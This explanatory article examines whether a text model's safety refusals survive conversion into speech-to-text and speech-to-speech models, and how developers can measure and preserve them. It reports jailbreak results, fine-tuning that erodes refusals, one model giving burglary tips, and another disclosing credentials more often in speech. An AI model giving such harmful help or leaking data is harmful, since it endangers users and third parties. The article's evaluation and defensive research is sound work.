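# Carrying a text model's safety training into models that listen and speak

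## How a text model becomes a model that listens and speaks

A voice assistant takes a spoken request and returns a spoken answer. Most voice assistants contain a large language model, a program trained mainly on writing that produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. This text model is called the backbone of the voice system. Its developers may already have trained it to refuse requests for help with burglary, weapons or fraud. To make it work with speech, developers add new components and often retrain the backbone as well. Either change can make the model less likely to refuse such requests.

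Speech models take spoken input and answer either in writing (speech-to-text) or in speech (speech-to-speech). A speech-to-speech model does this without separate recognition and synthesis systems around a text chatbot. The type of output matters because many published safety tests score only written answers, even when the model can speak.

### How a text model learns to refuse

Safety alignment is training that makes a model decline harmful requests and answer harmless ones. After pre-training, a model has only learned to predict the next token in a large body of text, so it will continue a question about burglary in whatever way that text makes likely. Safety alignment shifts the probabilities so that the most likely continuation is the start of a refusal. The tendency to refuse is stored in the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) as the model's grammar and general knowledge,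 not in a separate rule or filter, so later training for an unrelated purpose can disturb it.

One way to align a model is supervised fine-tuning, which trains it further on example requests and the wanted replies, making each token of those replies more probable. In *Moshi*, Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues (2024) describe a speech-to-speech model from the laboratory Kyutai that learned its refusals this way. They generated more than 20,000 hours of synthetic conversation, including some in which the user asks unethical or sexually explicit questions and the model refuses. The vast majority of the conversations, though, contain only questions that the model should answer, so the same training also teaches it to comply.

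Preference training uses comparisons between replies. In its older form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a separate reward model learns which replies people prefer, and the language model then learns to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the reward model and trains the language model on pairs of replies, making the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one. *Aligning Spoken Dialogue Models from User Interactions* (Wu, Mazaré and colleagues, 2025) uses DPO and related methods for Moshi, partly because a reward model would require people to listen to the spoken replies, or a recogniser to transcribe them, throughout training.

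Suppose a tester gives a model ten harmful and ten harmless requests. The model declines seven of the harmful requests, gives usable criminal advice on two and answers the last with a few seconds of babble. Its refusal rate on the harmful set is 70%. Its harmful compliance rate, the share of harmful requests that receive a harmful answer, is 20%. (Papers also call this the attack success rate, the unsafe rate or the jailbreak success rate.) If the model also declines one of the ten harmless requests, such as a question about changing a door lock, its over-refusal rate is 10%. The babble counts as neither a refusal nor a harmful answer, and the same is true of silence. Défossez and colleagues observed that weak speech models typically collapse into silence, and a silent model has a low harmful compliance rate without refusing anything.

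### The cascade

Wu and colleagues give an example that can illustrate all the designs. A user asks Moshi aloud for the best way to break into someone's house and adds that they are trying to steal something.

In a cascade, a speech recogniser first turns the question into a transcript. A text model reads the transcript and writes a reply, and a synthesiser reads the reply aloud. The text model therefore receives the burglary question as ordinary text and writes its refusal before the synthesiser produces any sound. Adding speech this way changes none of the text model's weights, and developers can do all of the alignment in text, as Wu and colleagues note. The remaining danger is mostly in recognition, because a wrong word in the transcript changes the request that the text model responds to.

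Developers have other reasons for abandoning this design. Défossez and colleagues put a cascade's typical delay at several seconds, compared with a few hundred milliseconds in human conversation. A transcript also loses emotion, accent and background sound. Finally, a cascade is designed for speakers who take turns, but overlapping speech takes up 10 to 20% of speaking time in human conversation.

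### A speech encoder and a projector

The next design removes the transcript. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes its standard parts as an acoustic encoder, a projector and a text backbone. The encoder turns the sound into a sequence of representations. A representation is the vector of numbers that a model holds at a given layer for a given input. The projector is a small network that maps these vectors into the backbone's input space, where the vectors for written tokens normally go.

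The burglary question lasts about 5.4 seconds. If the encoder emits one vector every 80 milliseconds, a common rate, the backbone receives the question as roughly 67 vectors, none of which need correspond to a word. The backbone must recognise from these vectors that the request is harmful, and it writes the refusal as text. Developers have to train the projector, but they can choose whether to train the encoder and the backbone as well. For safety, whether they change the backbone matters most.

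The result is a speech-to-text model. To make it speak, a developer can feed its text output to a speech synthesiser, as in a cascade, or train the model further to generate speech itself.

### Separate parts for reasoning and speaking

Alibaba's Qwen team calls the two parts of its design the Thinker and the Talker. The Thinker is a text model that also accepts speech. The Talker is a second, usually smaller network that produces audio tokens, which are numerical codes that a decoder turns into sound. *Mini-Omni-Reasoner* (2025) describes a sequence in which the encoder passes its output to the Thinker, the Thinker generates its reply token by token, and the Talker immediately turns each token into a run of audio tokens.

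The Thinker therefore produces any refusal of the burglary request, and the Talker speaks it. In the *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025), the Talker receives both the Thinker's text and its internal representations. In the *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025), it no longer receives the representations of text, only the text itself and features of the audio and video. The Qwen team gives as a reason that an external module, such as a safety filter, can now alter the Thinker's text before the Talker speaks it. However, the report puts the theoretical delay before the first sound at 234 milliseconds, so a filter that waits for a complete sentence loses much of the speed that people build these systems for. In the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026), the Talker still works from the Thinker's text, but text and speech tokens now alternate in a single stream. *XBot-Omni* (2026), a model for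 robots, has adopted that speech design.

The conversion always creates new weights in the Talker and may also change the Thinker's. Qwen3-Omni is harder to describe as a conversion because its pre-training mixes text and audio data from an early stage, so there may be no finished text chatbot with the same weights to compare it with.

### One model for text and audio streams

Moshi differs most from the cascade. It is built on Helium, a 7-billion-parameter text model that Kyutai pre-trained on 2.1 trillion tokens of English. An audio codec splits sound into 80-millisecond frames and encodes each frame as eight tokens. At each step, Moshi models 17 streams: eight for the user's audio, eight for its own and one for text. It processes both sides of the conversation continuously, so it can listen while it speaks, and nothing marks the end of a turn.

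The text stream, which Défossez and colleagues call the Inner Monologue, contains the words Moshi is speaking, aligned in time with the audio. A spoken word usually spans more time steps than it has text tokens, so about 65% of the stream's tokens are padding. The user's speech has no text stream. At each step, according to *RetroThinker* (2026), a large network called the Temporal Transformer, which starts out as a copy of Helium, reads all the streams and predicts the next text token. A small Depth Transformer then predicts the eight tokens of Moshi's own audio.

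The burglary request therefore never appears as text anywhere in the system. The model has to produce a refusal one token at a time in its text stream, and the matching audio follows almost immediately. The delay between the two streams is a setting, and Défossez and colleagues explain that whichever stream runs ahead determines the content of the other. The dialogue model uses no delay, but it generates the text token first within each step.

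In Wu and colleagues' example, after instruction training, Moshi offered tips on breaking into a house. After preference training, it declined and asked whether the user had a different question. This single exchange doesn't establish how often the model refuses, but it shows that having some refusal examples in the training data does not guarantee a refusal.

Helium's weights change at every stage of the conversion:

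| Stage of Moshi's training | Length | Text-only batches |
|---|---|---|
| Audio pre-training, all speakers in one stream | 1 million steps | half |
| Training on separated speakers | 100,000 steps | one tenth |
| Recorded telephone conversations | 10,000 batches | none |
| Synthetic conversations with Moshi, including refusals | 30,000 steps | none mentioned |

The text-only batches are meant to keep the model from forgetting what it learned from text. They come from Helium's pre-training data, so they protect its general language ability but don't specifically teach refusal.

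Some models fall between these designs. The survey *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (2025) describes SpeechGPT, which writes a reply as text and then produces the corresponding speech, and Mini-Omni and LLaMA-Omni, which generate text and speech in separate channels with the speech slightly delayed. Someone checking refusals needs to know how much text each model produces before the sound begins.

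### Why refusals might survive the conversion

If the backbone keeps its weights and the projector maps a spoken request close to its written equivalent, the backbone should respond to both in much the same way, so there is reason to hope that its safety training will carry over to speech. Some evidence supports this. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2026) tested three released models, Audio Flamingo 3, Kimi-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni, on spoken harmful requests. Before any further training, harmful compliance rates ranged from 0.19% to 7.69% on one test set and from about 3% to 14% on another. The paper attributes the refusals to text-based safety training. It scored only the models' text output.

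Most conversions, however, do change the backbone. Moshi's results show how much this can affect knowledge, though not refusals. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in text, Helium scored 54.3 and the finished Moshi 49.7. Trivia scores fell much more, from 56.4 for Helium with written questions to 22.8 for Moshi with spoken ones. The MMLU comparison is cleaner because it involves no audio and so mainly reflects the change in weights. Refusals may be more fragile than knowledge. Roh and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless audio could raise a model's rate of compliance with harmful requests to 87%, again in text output.

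Keeping the text model's weights unchanged doesn't guarantee that its safety training will work on speech either. Safety training uses written requests to teach the backbone which regions of its input space to refuse. Speech arrives as vectors that also reflect the speaker's voice, pace and recording conditions, and some of these vectors may fall outside the regions that training covered. Speech output is a separate problem because the Talker, or Moshi's Depth Transformer, contains weights that were not part of the text model's safety training.

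Some backbones have no safety training to carry over. For Helium, the backbone of Moshi, Défossez and colleagues describe pre-training on text but no safety stage before it became part of Moshi. Moshi was taught refusals at the end of its training, from synthetic speech. A developer with such a backbone has to teach refusals from scratch, and can check for this with little effort by testing the backbone in plain text before any conversion.

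### Four routes to a model that still refuses

Luo and colleagues find that research on attacks against audio models is well ahead of research on defences. The defences that concern the conversion from a text model fall into four types, which developers can combine.

- They can freeze the text model and train only the speech parts, so that the weights responsible for refusals stay as they were.
- They can align speech with text representations, so that a spoken request produces nearly the same internal state as its written version.
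- They can use distillation, which trains one model or one input route to reproduce the outputs of another, to make spoken replies copy the refusals that the text model gives in writing.
- They can apply preference training to pairs of safe and unsafe spoken replies.

### Why written refusals are partial evidence about spoken ones

A safety test on a speech-to-text model covers the encoder, the projector and the backbone. If a developer later trains the model to speak, that training may change the backbone, in which case the test result applies only to the earlier version. Even if the backbone stays the same, the test did not cover the parts that produce sound.

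Models can perform noticeably worse in speech than in text. In *Preserving Speech-to-Text LLM Capabilities in Speech-to-Speech Generation*, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen3-Omni's written and spoken answers to a set of spoken questions. It scored 83.00 in text and 71.33 in speech. They graded the spoken answers from transcripts, so unclear pronunciation and transcription errors probably account for part of the gap. They tested translation, question answering, dialogue and speed, but not refusals, so the size of any similar gap in safety is unknown.

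Readers can easily mistake a text result for a speech result, because researchers can evaluate a speaking model's text and ignore its voice. *Building Enterprise Realtime Voice Agents from Scratch* (2026) runs only Qwen3-Omni's Thinker, which takes in audio and outputs text. Roh and colleagues scored only the text of Qwen2.5-Omni, which can also speak. Défossez and colleagues scored only Moshi's text on ALERT, a safety benchmark. Moshi scored 83.05, compared with 99.18 for GPT-4 and 62.13 for Alpaca, an early open chatbot.

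How far such a result extends to speech depends on the design. If the Talker works from finished text, a written refusal is fairly good evidence that the spoken reply will also be a refusal. Moshi produces text and audio together, and the two can differ. With either design, a tester can transcribe the audio and compute the word error rate, the share of words wrong in a transcript, against the model's own text. A low rate indicates that the speech follows the text, but a single missing "can't" barely changes the average, so testers also need to read the transcripts of the refusals.

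## Testing how much of the text model's safety survives

After adding speech to a text model, a developer needs to know how many refusals the model has lost and which part of the conversion caused the loss. Both require comparing the finished model's harmful compliance rate with two other measurements made using the same harmful questions, because the rate alone doesn't show where the model started.

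### Three measurements on the same questions

The tester gives the same questions to the backbone as text, to the speech model as text, and to the speech model as speech. A difference between the two sets of text results comes from the weights that the conversion changed. If the speech model's results differ between text and speech, the difference comes from the speech route, meaning the encoder, the projector and the way the backbone responds to the vectors they produce.

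Take some invented numbers. The backbone gives harmful answers to 2% of the questions. The speech model gives them to 8% when the questions are typed and to 18% when they are spoken. Harmful compliance has risen by 16 points, 6 of them from changed weights and 10 from the speech route, so this developer has two repairs to make. More lopsided results, also invented, would suggest where to start:

| Backbone, typed | Speech model, typed | Speech model, spoken | Main cause | Repair to try first |
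|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 17% | 18% | Changed weights | Freeze the backbone, or repeat its safety training |
| 2% | 2% | 18% | Speech route | Align speech with text representations, or distil text refusals into the speech route |
| 17% | 17% | 18% | A backbone with weak safety alignment | Teach refusals, by supervised fine-tuning or preference training |

The split between the two causes is approximate because training a backbone on speech can change how it responds to speech without changing its answers to typed questions. That damage appears in the second difference even though changed weights caused it. If the developer froze the backbone, the first two results should agree apart from chance. If they don't, the tester has probably changed something else between the runs, such as the system prompt (the standing instructions given to a model before the user's request).

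Everything else has to stay fixed too, including the randomness setting and the judge that labels the answers. The words in the recordings must also match the text. *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a set of safety tests for speech models, discarded every synthetic recording whose transcript had a word error rate above 5%. This kind of filter can change the mix of voices. In *VoxSafeBench*, it removed 9.2% of the recordings in African English accents, 6.8% of those in Indian English, and 1.4% to 5.3% of those in varieties of Chinese.

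Small differences are hard to interpret when the test set is small. With 100 questions, the 95% margin of error on the invented 6-point difference is about 6 points either way, so the true loss could be almost nothing. With 500 questions, the margin falls below 3 points. Because every question goes through all three runs, the tester can also list the questions that the backbone refused and the speech model answered. This list is often more useful for finding the cause than the averages are.

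For a speech-to-speech model, the tester should score the reply to a spoken question twice, once from the model's own text and once from a transcript of its audio. The transcript score is a fourth number, which covers the parts of the model that produce sound. None of the studies discussed below reports it.

### Qwen-Audio and Qwen2-Audio in 2024

In *Audio Is the Achilles' Heel*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2024) made all three measurements for Qwen-Audio and Qwen2-Audio, two early speech-to-text models from Alibaba. They turned 350 harmful questions in seven categories into speech with a Google synthesiser. Each model answered every question five times, and Llama Guard 3, a model trained to detect harmful content, judged the answers.

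Each spoken question came with a written instruction to generate detailed steps, which by itself makes harmful answers more likely. Adding it to typed questions raised harmful compliance in Qwen-7B-Chat, the text model used as the backbone, from 2.17% to 7.09%. A fair comparison therefore uses the typed runs that included the instruction. The table gives the share of all answers that were harmful, for the two Qwen models and for two sizes of SALMONN, another speech-to-text model.

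| Speech model | Backbone, typed | Speech model, typed | Speech model, spoken | First difference | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Audio | 7.09% | 19.49% | 56.65% | +12.40 | +37.16 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 7.09% | 10.93% | 28.11% | +3.84 | +17.18 |
| SALMONN-7B | 61.68% | 50.46% | 52.06% | −11.22 | +1.60 |
| SALMONN-13B | 61.77% | 62.57% | 68.76% | +0.80 | +6.19 |

Both Qwen models became less safe at each step, and switching to speech input reduced safety more than changing the weights did. The newer model did better at both steps. Yang and colleagues also report a stricter measure, the share of questions that drew at least one harmful answer in five attempts. By this measure, the two models were on average 45.15 points worse on speech than the backbone was on text. Roughly 14 of those points were present with typed questions, and the other 31 appeared only with speech.

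The researchers attribute the first difference to training on audio, which they think diluted the backbone's safety alignment. Work on other abilities makes this plausible. In *Towards Holistic Evaluation of Large Audio-Language Models*, a survey of tests for audio models, Yang, Ho and Lee (2025) conclude that these models follow instructions markedly less well than their backbones, which they interpret as forgetting during the adaptation to audio. But the first difference measures a loss only if the speech model started from the text model it is compared with. If Alibaba built its audio models from a version of Qwen-7B without chat training, part of the difference would be safety that the speech models never had.

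### SALMONN, whose backbone had no safety alignment

SALMONN's backbone is Vicuna, an open chatbot without safety alignment. With typed questions and the added instruction, about 62% of Vicuna's answers were harmful at both model sizes. The rate for the smaller SALMONN model, SALMONN-7B, was 11 points lower than its backbone's, but Yang and colleagues found that this came from its many irrelevant answers rather than from better safety. An irrelevant answer to a question about making drugs, for example, is harmless.

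The openings of the answers help distinguish refusals from failed attempts to answer. Qwen2-Audio's safe answers mostly opened with an apology or a statement that it could not help, and its harmful ones with phrases such as "Step 1". SALMONN-7B's safe and harmful answers opened in much the same way, which suggests that it was trying to answer everything and often failing. Qwen-Audio and SALMONN-13B showed the same pattern, so even Qwen-Audio's answers that the judge rated safe were often not refusals.

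If a model complies with fewer harmful requests after conversion, and the developer hasn't added safety training, it has most likely become worse at answering. Testers can usually detect this by asking a handful of harmless questions.

### Newer models refuse about as often in speech as in text

The 2026 results look very different. Wang and colleagues gave eight model variants explicit harmful requests from 20 categories, typed and spoken, in English and Chinese. In English, Qwen3-Omni refused 98.0% of the typed requests and 98.2% of the clearly spoken ones. Kimi-Audio refused 99.4% and 98.5%, and Xiaomi's MiMo-Audio 93.3% and 94.3%. Gemini 3 Pro refused more of the spoken requests (92.1%) than the typed ones (82.5%). Varying the speakers' accents, ages and emotions and adding background noise to some recordings hardly changed the English figures.

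Several of these models can speak, but the scores cover only the wording of their replies, because the judge, DeepSeek-V3, is a text model. Wang and colleagues didn't test any backbones, so their figures give only the second difference. A model could refuse equally often in both forms and still have lost much of its backbone's safety.

Better training probably explains part of the contrast with 2024. Qwen2-Audio already lost less than half as much safety on spoken input as Qwen-Audio had, and Qwen3-Omni's developers mixed text and audio from early in pre-training. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave harmful answers in only 0.44% of attempts on spoken questions from Yang and colleagues. Yang and colleagues suggest that Google trained the model on several kinds of input from the start, though they could not verify this. They also note that Gemini's service has a separate safety filter.

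But the results also depend heavily on how researchers test. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations*, tested Qwen2-Audio on AdvBench, a standard set of 520 harmful requests. It gave harmful answers to 2.31% of the typed requests and to an average of 1.84% of the spoken ones. In the 2024 test, the figure for spoken requests was 28.11%. Both tests used the same model, so newer training can't explain the gap.

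The two tests differ in several ways. Feng and colleagues told the model to respond to the speech, without asking for detailed steps. They also used different questions and a different judge, and they set the model to give its most probable answer each time, whereas Yang and colleagues sampled answers at random. Yang and colleagues' request for detailed steps is the most obvious explanation, since it more than tripled the rate for Qwen-7B-Chat. But they included it in both the typed and the spoken runs, so it could have widened the gap between them only if it had a stronger effect when the question was spoken. Nobody has run an experiment to separate these factors.

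The 2026 figures are the better guide to how a current model from a large laboratory handles plain spoken requests. They are weaker evidence for a developer who attaches an encoder to an open text model on a modest budget, because that developer's training may be more like the 2024 conversions. Testing the converted model costs far less than converting it did.

GPT-4o, the OpenAI model behind an early spoken assistant, is harder to compare. Wang and colleagues report that its audio version refused 97.0% of clearly spoken English requests, but it did not support the text-only input that the comparison needs. OpenAI also deprecated it before Wang's team ran their follow-up studies. Outside testers therefore have little chance of measuring its second difference now, and must rely on what OpenAI published, such as its 2024 GPT-4o system card (a developer's report on a model's risks and safety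 tests).

### Risks that a plain harmful question misses

A model can refuse typed and spoken requests at similar rates and still refuse too few of both. Wang and colleagues also used jailbreaks, which are requests written to get around a model's refusals. Qwen3-Omni refused 43.6% of typed, single-message English jailbreaks and 44.2% of spoken ones. Speech did not lower its refusal rate, but it failed to refuse more than half of the jailbreaks in either form.

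Some safeguards also carry over less well than others. When a request involved repeating, formatting or saving credentials such as account numbers and passwords, Gemini 3 Pro disclosed them in 23.9% of typed cases and 77.7% of clearly spoken ones. Yet the same model refused explicit harmful requests more often in speech than in text. A test set with only questions about crime and violence would have missed the problem, so the questions should cover every kind of request that the developer expects the backbone to refuse.

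The test also covers only harm that is in the words. In another part of VoxSafeBench, the words are harmless but the speaker's voice changes what a good answer would be, as when a child asks how to use a power drill. When asked directly, Qwen3-Omni correctly identified a child's voice 90.0% of the time, but it took the child into account in only 0.5% of its answers to such requests.

To measure this, Wang and colleagues added a sentence to the typed request stating that the speaker was a child, then compared the same model's responses to text and audio. Gemini 3 Pro responded appropriately to 85.0% of these requests when it read that the user was a child, and to 39.5% when it could only hear it. This difference serves the same purpose as the second difference in the main test.

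The emotion in a speaker's voice can also affect how often a model gives harmful answers. Feng and colleagues recorded each AdvBench request in a neutral voice and in five emotional ones, keeping the words and the speaker the same. MiniCPM-o 2.6 gave harmful answers to 3.27% of the neutral recordings, 8.01% of the angry ones, and 16.92% of those with the most intense anger. Qwen2.5-Omni stayed below 0.4% throughout. No single emotion was the most dangerous for every model, so a tester with only one synthetic voice should treat the spoken result as provisional.

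### Failing to refuse is different from giving harmful help

Feng and colleagues scored every answer in two ways. First, they searched for typical refusal phrases, such as "I am sorry", and counted any answer without one as a failure to refuse. Second, they used GPT-4o to judge whether the answer followed the request and contained harmful information.

The two methods give very different results for SALMONN-7B. Its non-refusal rate rose from 19.81% for typed requests to an average of 86.95% for spoken ones, while its harmful compliance rate rose only from 23.65% to 28.12%. On at least 58.8% of the spoken requests, the model neither used a refusal phrase nor gave harmful help. Switching to speech therefore removed most of its refusals, but most of the responses that replaced them would not have helped someone with bad intentions.

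The typed results also show that a chatbot without safety alignment may refuse often. SALMONN-7B used a refusal phrase in about 80% of its typed answers on AdvBench, even though Vicuna had no safety alignment. Vicuna may have learned such phrases from ordinary chat data.

Searching for refusal phrases can also miss harmful answers. On typed requests, SALMONN-7B's harmful compliance rate was higher than its non-refusal rate, so some answers must have contained a refusal phrase and still been harmful. The problem is clearer with SpeechGPT, which lacked a refusal phrase in 8.85% of its answers to typed requests, while the judge found 19.04% harmful. When the requests were spoken, its non-refusal rate rose to 29.61% but its harmful compliance rate fell to 15.06%, so the two methods lead to opposite conclusions about whether speech made it less safe.

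Of the ten models in the study, nine refused less often in speech as measured by the first method, but only six gave more harmful answers as measured by the second. Some of the models, including SpeechGPT and Qwen2.5-Omni, can speak, but both methods work on text.

A tester needs both the refusal rate and the harmful compliance rate because they help identify different repairs. A model that has stopped refusing but answers incoherently may become dangerous as soon as its developer improves its understanding of speech. The harmful compliance rate alone would not reveal this risk until after the improvement.

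*SpeechJBB* (Ceccatelli, Jeon and Adelani, 2026) tested nine models on 100 harmful requests, spoken in five European languages and in mixtures of two languages. GPT-4.1 sorted the answers into three categories. A refusal declines the request, gives a safety disclaimer or is empty. A deflection neither refuses nor addresses the request, for example by changing the subject. A jailbroken answer complies at least in part without refusing.

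Counting deflections separately from refusals and jailbroken answers affects how to interpret some results. Audio Flamingo 3 transcribed each request before answering the transcript, because it otherwise tended to describe the audio. When speakers mixed two languages other than English, its refusal rate was about 22 points lower than for single-language requests, but deflections rose by about 18 points and jailbroken answers by only 4. Counting only refusals would have made the model look far more dangerous than it was. Voxtral rarely deflected and complied with 46.8% of single-language requests, so its low refusal rate did reflect harmful help.

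Ceccatelli and colleagues checked the automatic judge against two human annotators on 180 answers. The judge agreed with the annotators 85% of the time, and they agreed with each other 86.7% of the time. Of the annotators' 24 disagreements, 21 were between deflection and harmful compliance, and none were between refusal and compliance. Automatic judging is therefore fairly reliable for counting refusals, but people should read a sample of the borderline answers.

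Their rule for empty answers is less suitable for speech-to-speech models, because it would count a weak model's silence as safe behaviour. VoxSafeBench has a similar weakness, since it counts evasive answers without harmful content as refusals. Anyone testing a converted model would do better to count refusals, deflections, harmful answers, and empty or unintelligible output separately. The same four counts on harmless requests would show over-refusal.

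### Retesting after each training step

A good safety result after conversion applies only until someone trains the model again. Roh and colleagues show that even a little further training can weaken the model's safety. They fine-tuned Audio Flamingo 3, Kimi-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni on spoken questions with harmless answers, such as trivia, changing only the backbone and keeping the audio encoder frozen. The scores again cover only written replies to spoken harmful requests.

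Before fine-tuning, Kimi-Audio's harmful compliance rate on AdvBench was 4.62%. It was 5.38% after fine-tuning on a randomly chosen quarter of one trivia set, 2.88% after half of the set, and 32.69% after three quarters. A developer who saw only the half-set result would have concluded that the training was safe, or even helpful. The other two models' rates rose in every random run, from 7.69% to as much as 24.62% for Audio Flamingo 3 and from 0.19% to as much as 12.31% for Qwen2.5-Omni. Fine-tuning on some other selections of harmless recordings weakened safety considerably more.

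Ordinary quality checks would not have caught the loss of safety. One fine-tuned version of Kimi-Audio complied with about 66% of the harmful AdvBench requests, yet its score on a spoken reasoning test fell only from 63.7% to 58.4%. A fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Omni that complied with about 30% of the requests scored slightly higher on reasoning than the original model.

The easiest remedy Roh and colleagues tried was a written system prompt telling the model to refuse illegal, harmful or dangerous requests. They applied it to the worst-affected versions they had chosen for this test. Harmful compliance on AdvBench fell to zero for Kimi-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3 and to 0.58% for Qwen2.5-Omni. On their second test set, Qwen2.5-Omni's rate fell to 5.92%, still above its 3.41% before fine-tuning. The reasoning scores come from models without the prompt, so they don't show how much the prompt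 reduces helpfulness. The protection also depends on every later operator keeping the prompt in place.

Changes to the training data gave less consistent protection. Screening the harmless recordings lowered Audio Flamingo 3's harmful compliance in every setting, but Qwen2.5-Omni's still rose in most of them. Training on examples with step-by-step reasoning raised both models' AdvBench rates by less than one point. Roh and colleagues observed that the models sometimes began to comply and then corrected themselves while reasoning. They did not try this training with Kimi-Audio.

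Whether the training questions were spoken or written affected safety in ways that would be hard to predict. When the researchers fine-tuned Audio Flamingo 3 on a quarter of the trivia set, chosen for the comparison, its harmful compliance on AdvBench rose to 20.19% with spoken questions and fell to 2.12% with transcripts of the same questions. For Qwen2.5-Omni, harmful compliance was higher after training on transcripts (16.35%) than on speech (9.42%). All the harmful requests in these tests were spoken, so the results don't show whether refusals of typed requests also weakened.

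Developers should therefore repeat both speech-model measurements, typed and spoken, after every step that changes weights. In a typical conversion, those steps are training the projector, any fine-tuning of the backbone, and training the model to generate speech. The original backbone needs testing only once, as long as the questions and the judge stay the same. Saving a copy of the model at each step lets the developer return to the last version that passed. A customer who adapts a released model to medical dictation or telephone banking also adds a training step, so the original developer's safety results no longer apply to that customer's version.

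## Freezing the text model and training only the speech parts

If further training can remove the text model's refusals, the obvious precaution is to freeze its weights. Each training example still passes through the frozen weights, but training adjusts only the weights of the new speech parts.

Whether freezing preserves refusals depends on which part is frozen. In fine-tuning experiments by Roh and colleagues, models lost refusals even though the audio encoder stayed frozen. The damaged models could still detect that a request was harmful, but they no longer declined it. The loss was therefore in the backbone, somewhere between recognising harm and acting on it, and freezing the encoder alone does not protect that step.

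### How PRIME-Speech adds a voice to a frozen model

Hu and colleagues at Microsoft built PRIME-Speech, a speech-to-speech model. They froze the encoder, projector and backbone of Phi-4-MM, a speech-to-text model, then trained a new audio branch with 10 layers and about 2 billion parameters.

The audio branch takes its input from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the backbone. At each step, the vector at that layer continues through the remaining backbone layers, which choose the next text token exactly as they did before. The vector also enters the audio branch, together with a vector for the previous text token and an average of the audio tokens from the previous step. The branch then produces up to four audio tokens, or 0.16 seconds of sound. The text usually finishes before the speech, so padding fills the text stream until the speech ends.

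In the first of two training stages, the branch learns to predict one audio token at a time from about 100,000 hours (after weighting) of read speech, translations and answers to questions. In the second, it trains for another 20,000 steps on predicting several tokens at once. Hu and colleagues list no safety data for either stage, so the branch may have been trained on few spoken refusals.

They summarise the design in one equation, given here with words in place of most of the symbols:

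P(text, audio | input) = P_frozen(text | input) × P_audio(audio | text, internal states)

The left side is the probability that the model answers an input with a particular written reply and a particular sound. The first factor on the right is the frozen model's probability of writing that reply. The second is the audio branch's probability of producing that sound, given the reply and the vectors from inside the backbone. Only the second factor depends on the newly trained weights. (In live use, the branch sees only the text written up to the previous step.)

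### Freeze-Omni's training stages

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Freeze-Omni*, had further to go, because they started from a text chatbot with no speech input, Alibaba's Qwen2-7B-Instruct. Their result is also a speech-to-speech model. They froze the chatbot throughout and trained the input and output parts separately:

| Part | Stage | What they trained | Training material |
|---|---|---|---|
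| Input | 1 | The speech encoder, as an ordinary speech recogniser | 110,000 hours of transcribed speech |
| Input | 2 | The encoder, the projector and a few extra input vectors, so that the backbone writes out the transcript | The same recordings |
| Input | 3 | A trained prompt and a turn-taking classifier | 60,000 conversations with spoken questions and written answers |
| Output | 1 | An audio codec | About 3,000 hours of synthetic speech |
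| Output | 2 | A speech decoder that turns text into audio tokens | The same speech with its text |
| Output | 3 | An additional decoder that reads the backbone's internal states | The same 60,000 conversations, with spoken answers |

The trained prompt is a set of vectors placed before each spoken question. It leads the backbone to answer the question instead of transcribing it, and it is the only part of the speech input route that changes in input stage 3.

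Wang, Li and colleagues replaced the original answers in the 60,000 conversations with new ones written by Qwen2. They therefore trained the prompt to draw out answers that Qwen2 would already give to the written questions, including any refusals. They don't say how many of the questions were harmful.

### What freezing guarantees

For a given input, the frozen model is exactly as likely to write each possible reply as it was before the conversion. This follows from the equation because, for any written reply, the probabilities of all the sounds the audio branch could produce add up to 1, whatever the branch has learned. Summing over those sounds leaves only the frozen model's probability of writing that reply. If the speech-to-text model declined 97% of a set of spoken harmful requests in writing, PRIME-Speech will also decline 97% of them in writing, apart from chance.

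The guarantee holds only if the text never depends on the new audio. PRIME-Speech meets this condition because its two branches keep separate memories. Moshi would not meet it even with frozen weights, because the network that generates its text also takes as input the audio Moshi has just produced.

The guarantee also covers different inputs in the two systems. Hu and colleagues froze a model that could already process speech, so its written replies to both typed and spoken requests stay the same. Wang, Li and colleagues froze a model that had never received speech, so freezing preserves only its replies to typed requests.

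Measured scores can still differ slightly. On a dialogue test with 179 turns, PRIME-Speech's written answers scored 80.45% and the original speech-to-text model's scored 79.33%, a difference of two turns. Hu and colleagues don't explain the difference, but small numerical differences between runs could change a few answers. If one or two refusals change after a conversion, a tester should repeat the run before concluding that the weights have changed.

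The equation also implies a limit on how often the finished model can refuse aloud. In a made-up example, the frozen model declines 90% of harmful requests in writing, and the audio branch speaks 98% of those refusals correctly. If the branch never turns a harmful written answer into a spoken refusal, the spoken refusal rate is 0.90 × 0.98, or 88.2%. A better audio branch could raise the rate to 90% but no higher.

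### Weaknesses that remain in the speech route

Freezing preserves a model's weaknesses along with its refusals. If the original speech-to-text model fails to recognise some spoken requests as harmful, PRIME-Speech will fail on the same requests. Training the audio branch can't help, because the written reply doesn't depend on it.

Freeze-Omni's encoder and projector do change during training, so they could learn to represent harmful speech better. But a frozen backbone doesn't guarantee that speech will work as well as text. Wang, Li and colleagues compared Freeze-Omni's answers to spoken questions with Qwen2's answers to the same questions in text, scoring only written output in both cases:

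| Question set | Qwen2, typed questions | Freeze-Omni, spoken questions |
|---|---|---|
| Web Questions | 45.13% | 44.73% |
| LLaMA-Questions | 77.67% | 72% |
| Trivia QA | 63.93% | 53.88% |

None of the 10-point loss on Trivia QA can come from changed backbone weights, because there weren't any. Recognition errors are one likely cause. When the model transcribed English speech, its word error rate was 3.82% on clear recordings and 9.79% on more difficult ones. A misheard name can ruin a trivia question, and in the same way a misheard noun can make a harmful request look harmless. Wang, Li and colleagues report no safety test and no over-refusal test, so their results don't show whether refusals declined too. (Freeze-Omni's scores on VoiceBench, a separate test for voice assistants, are covered under helpfulness.)

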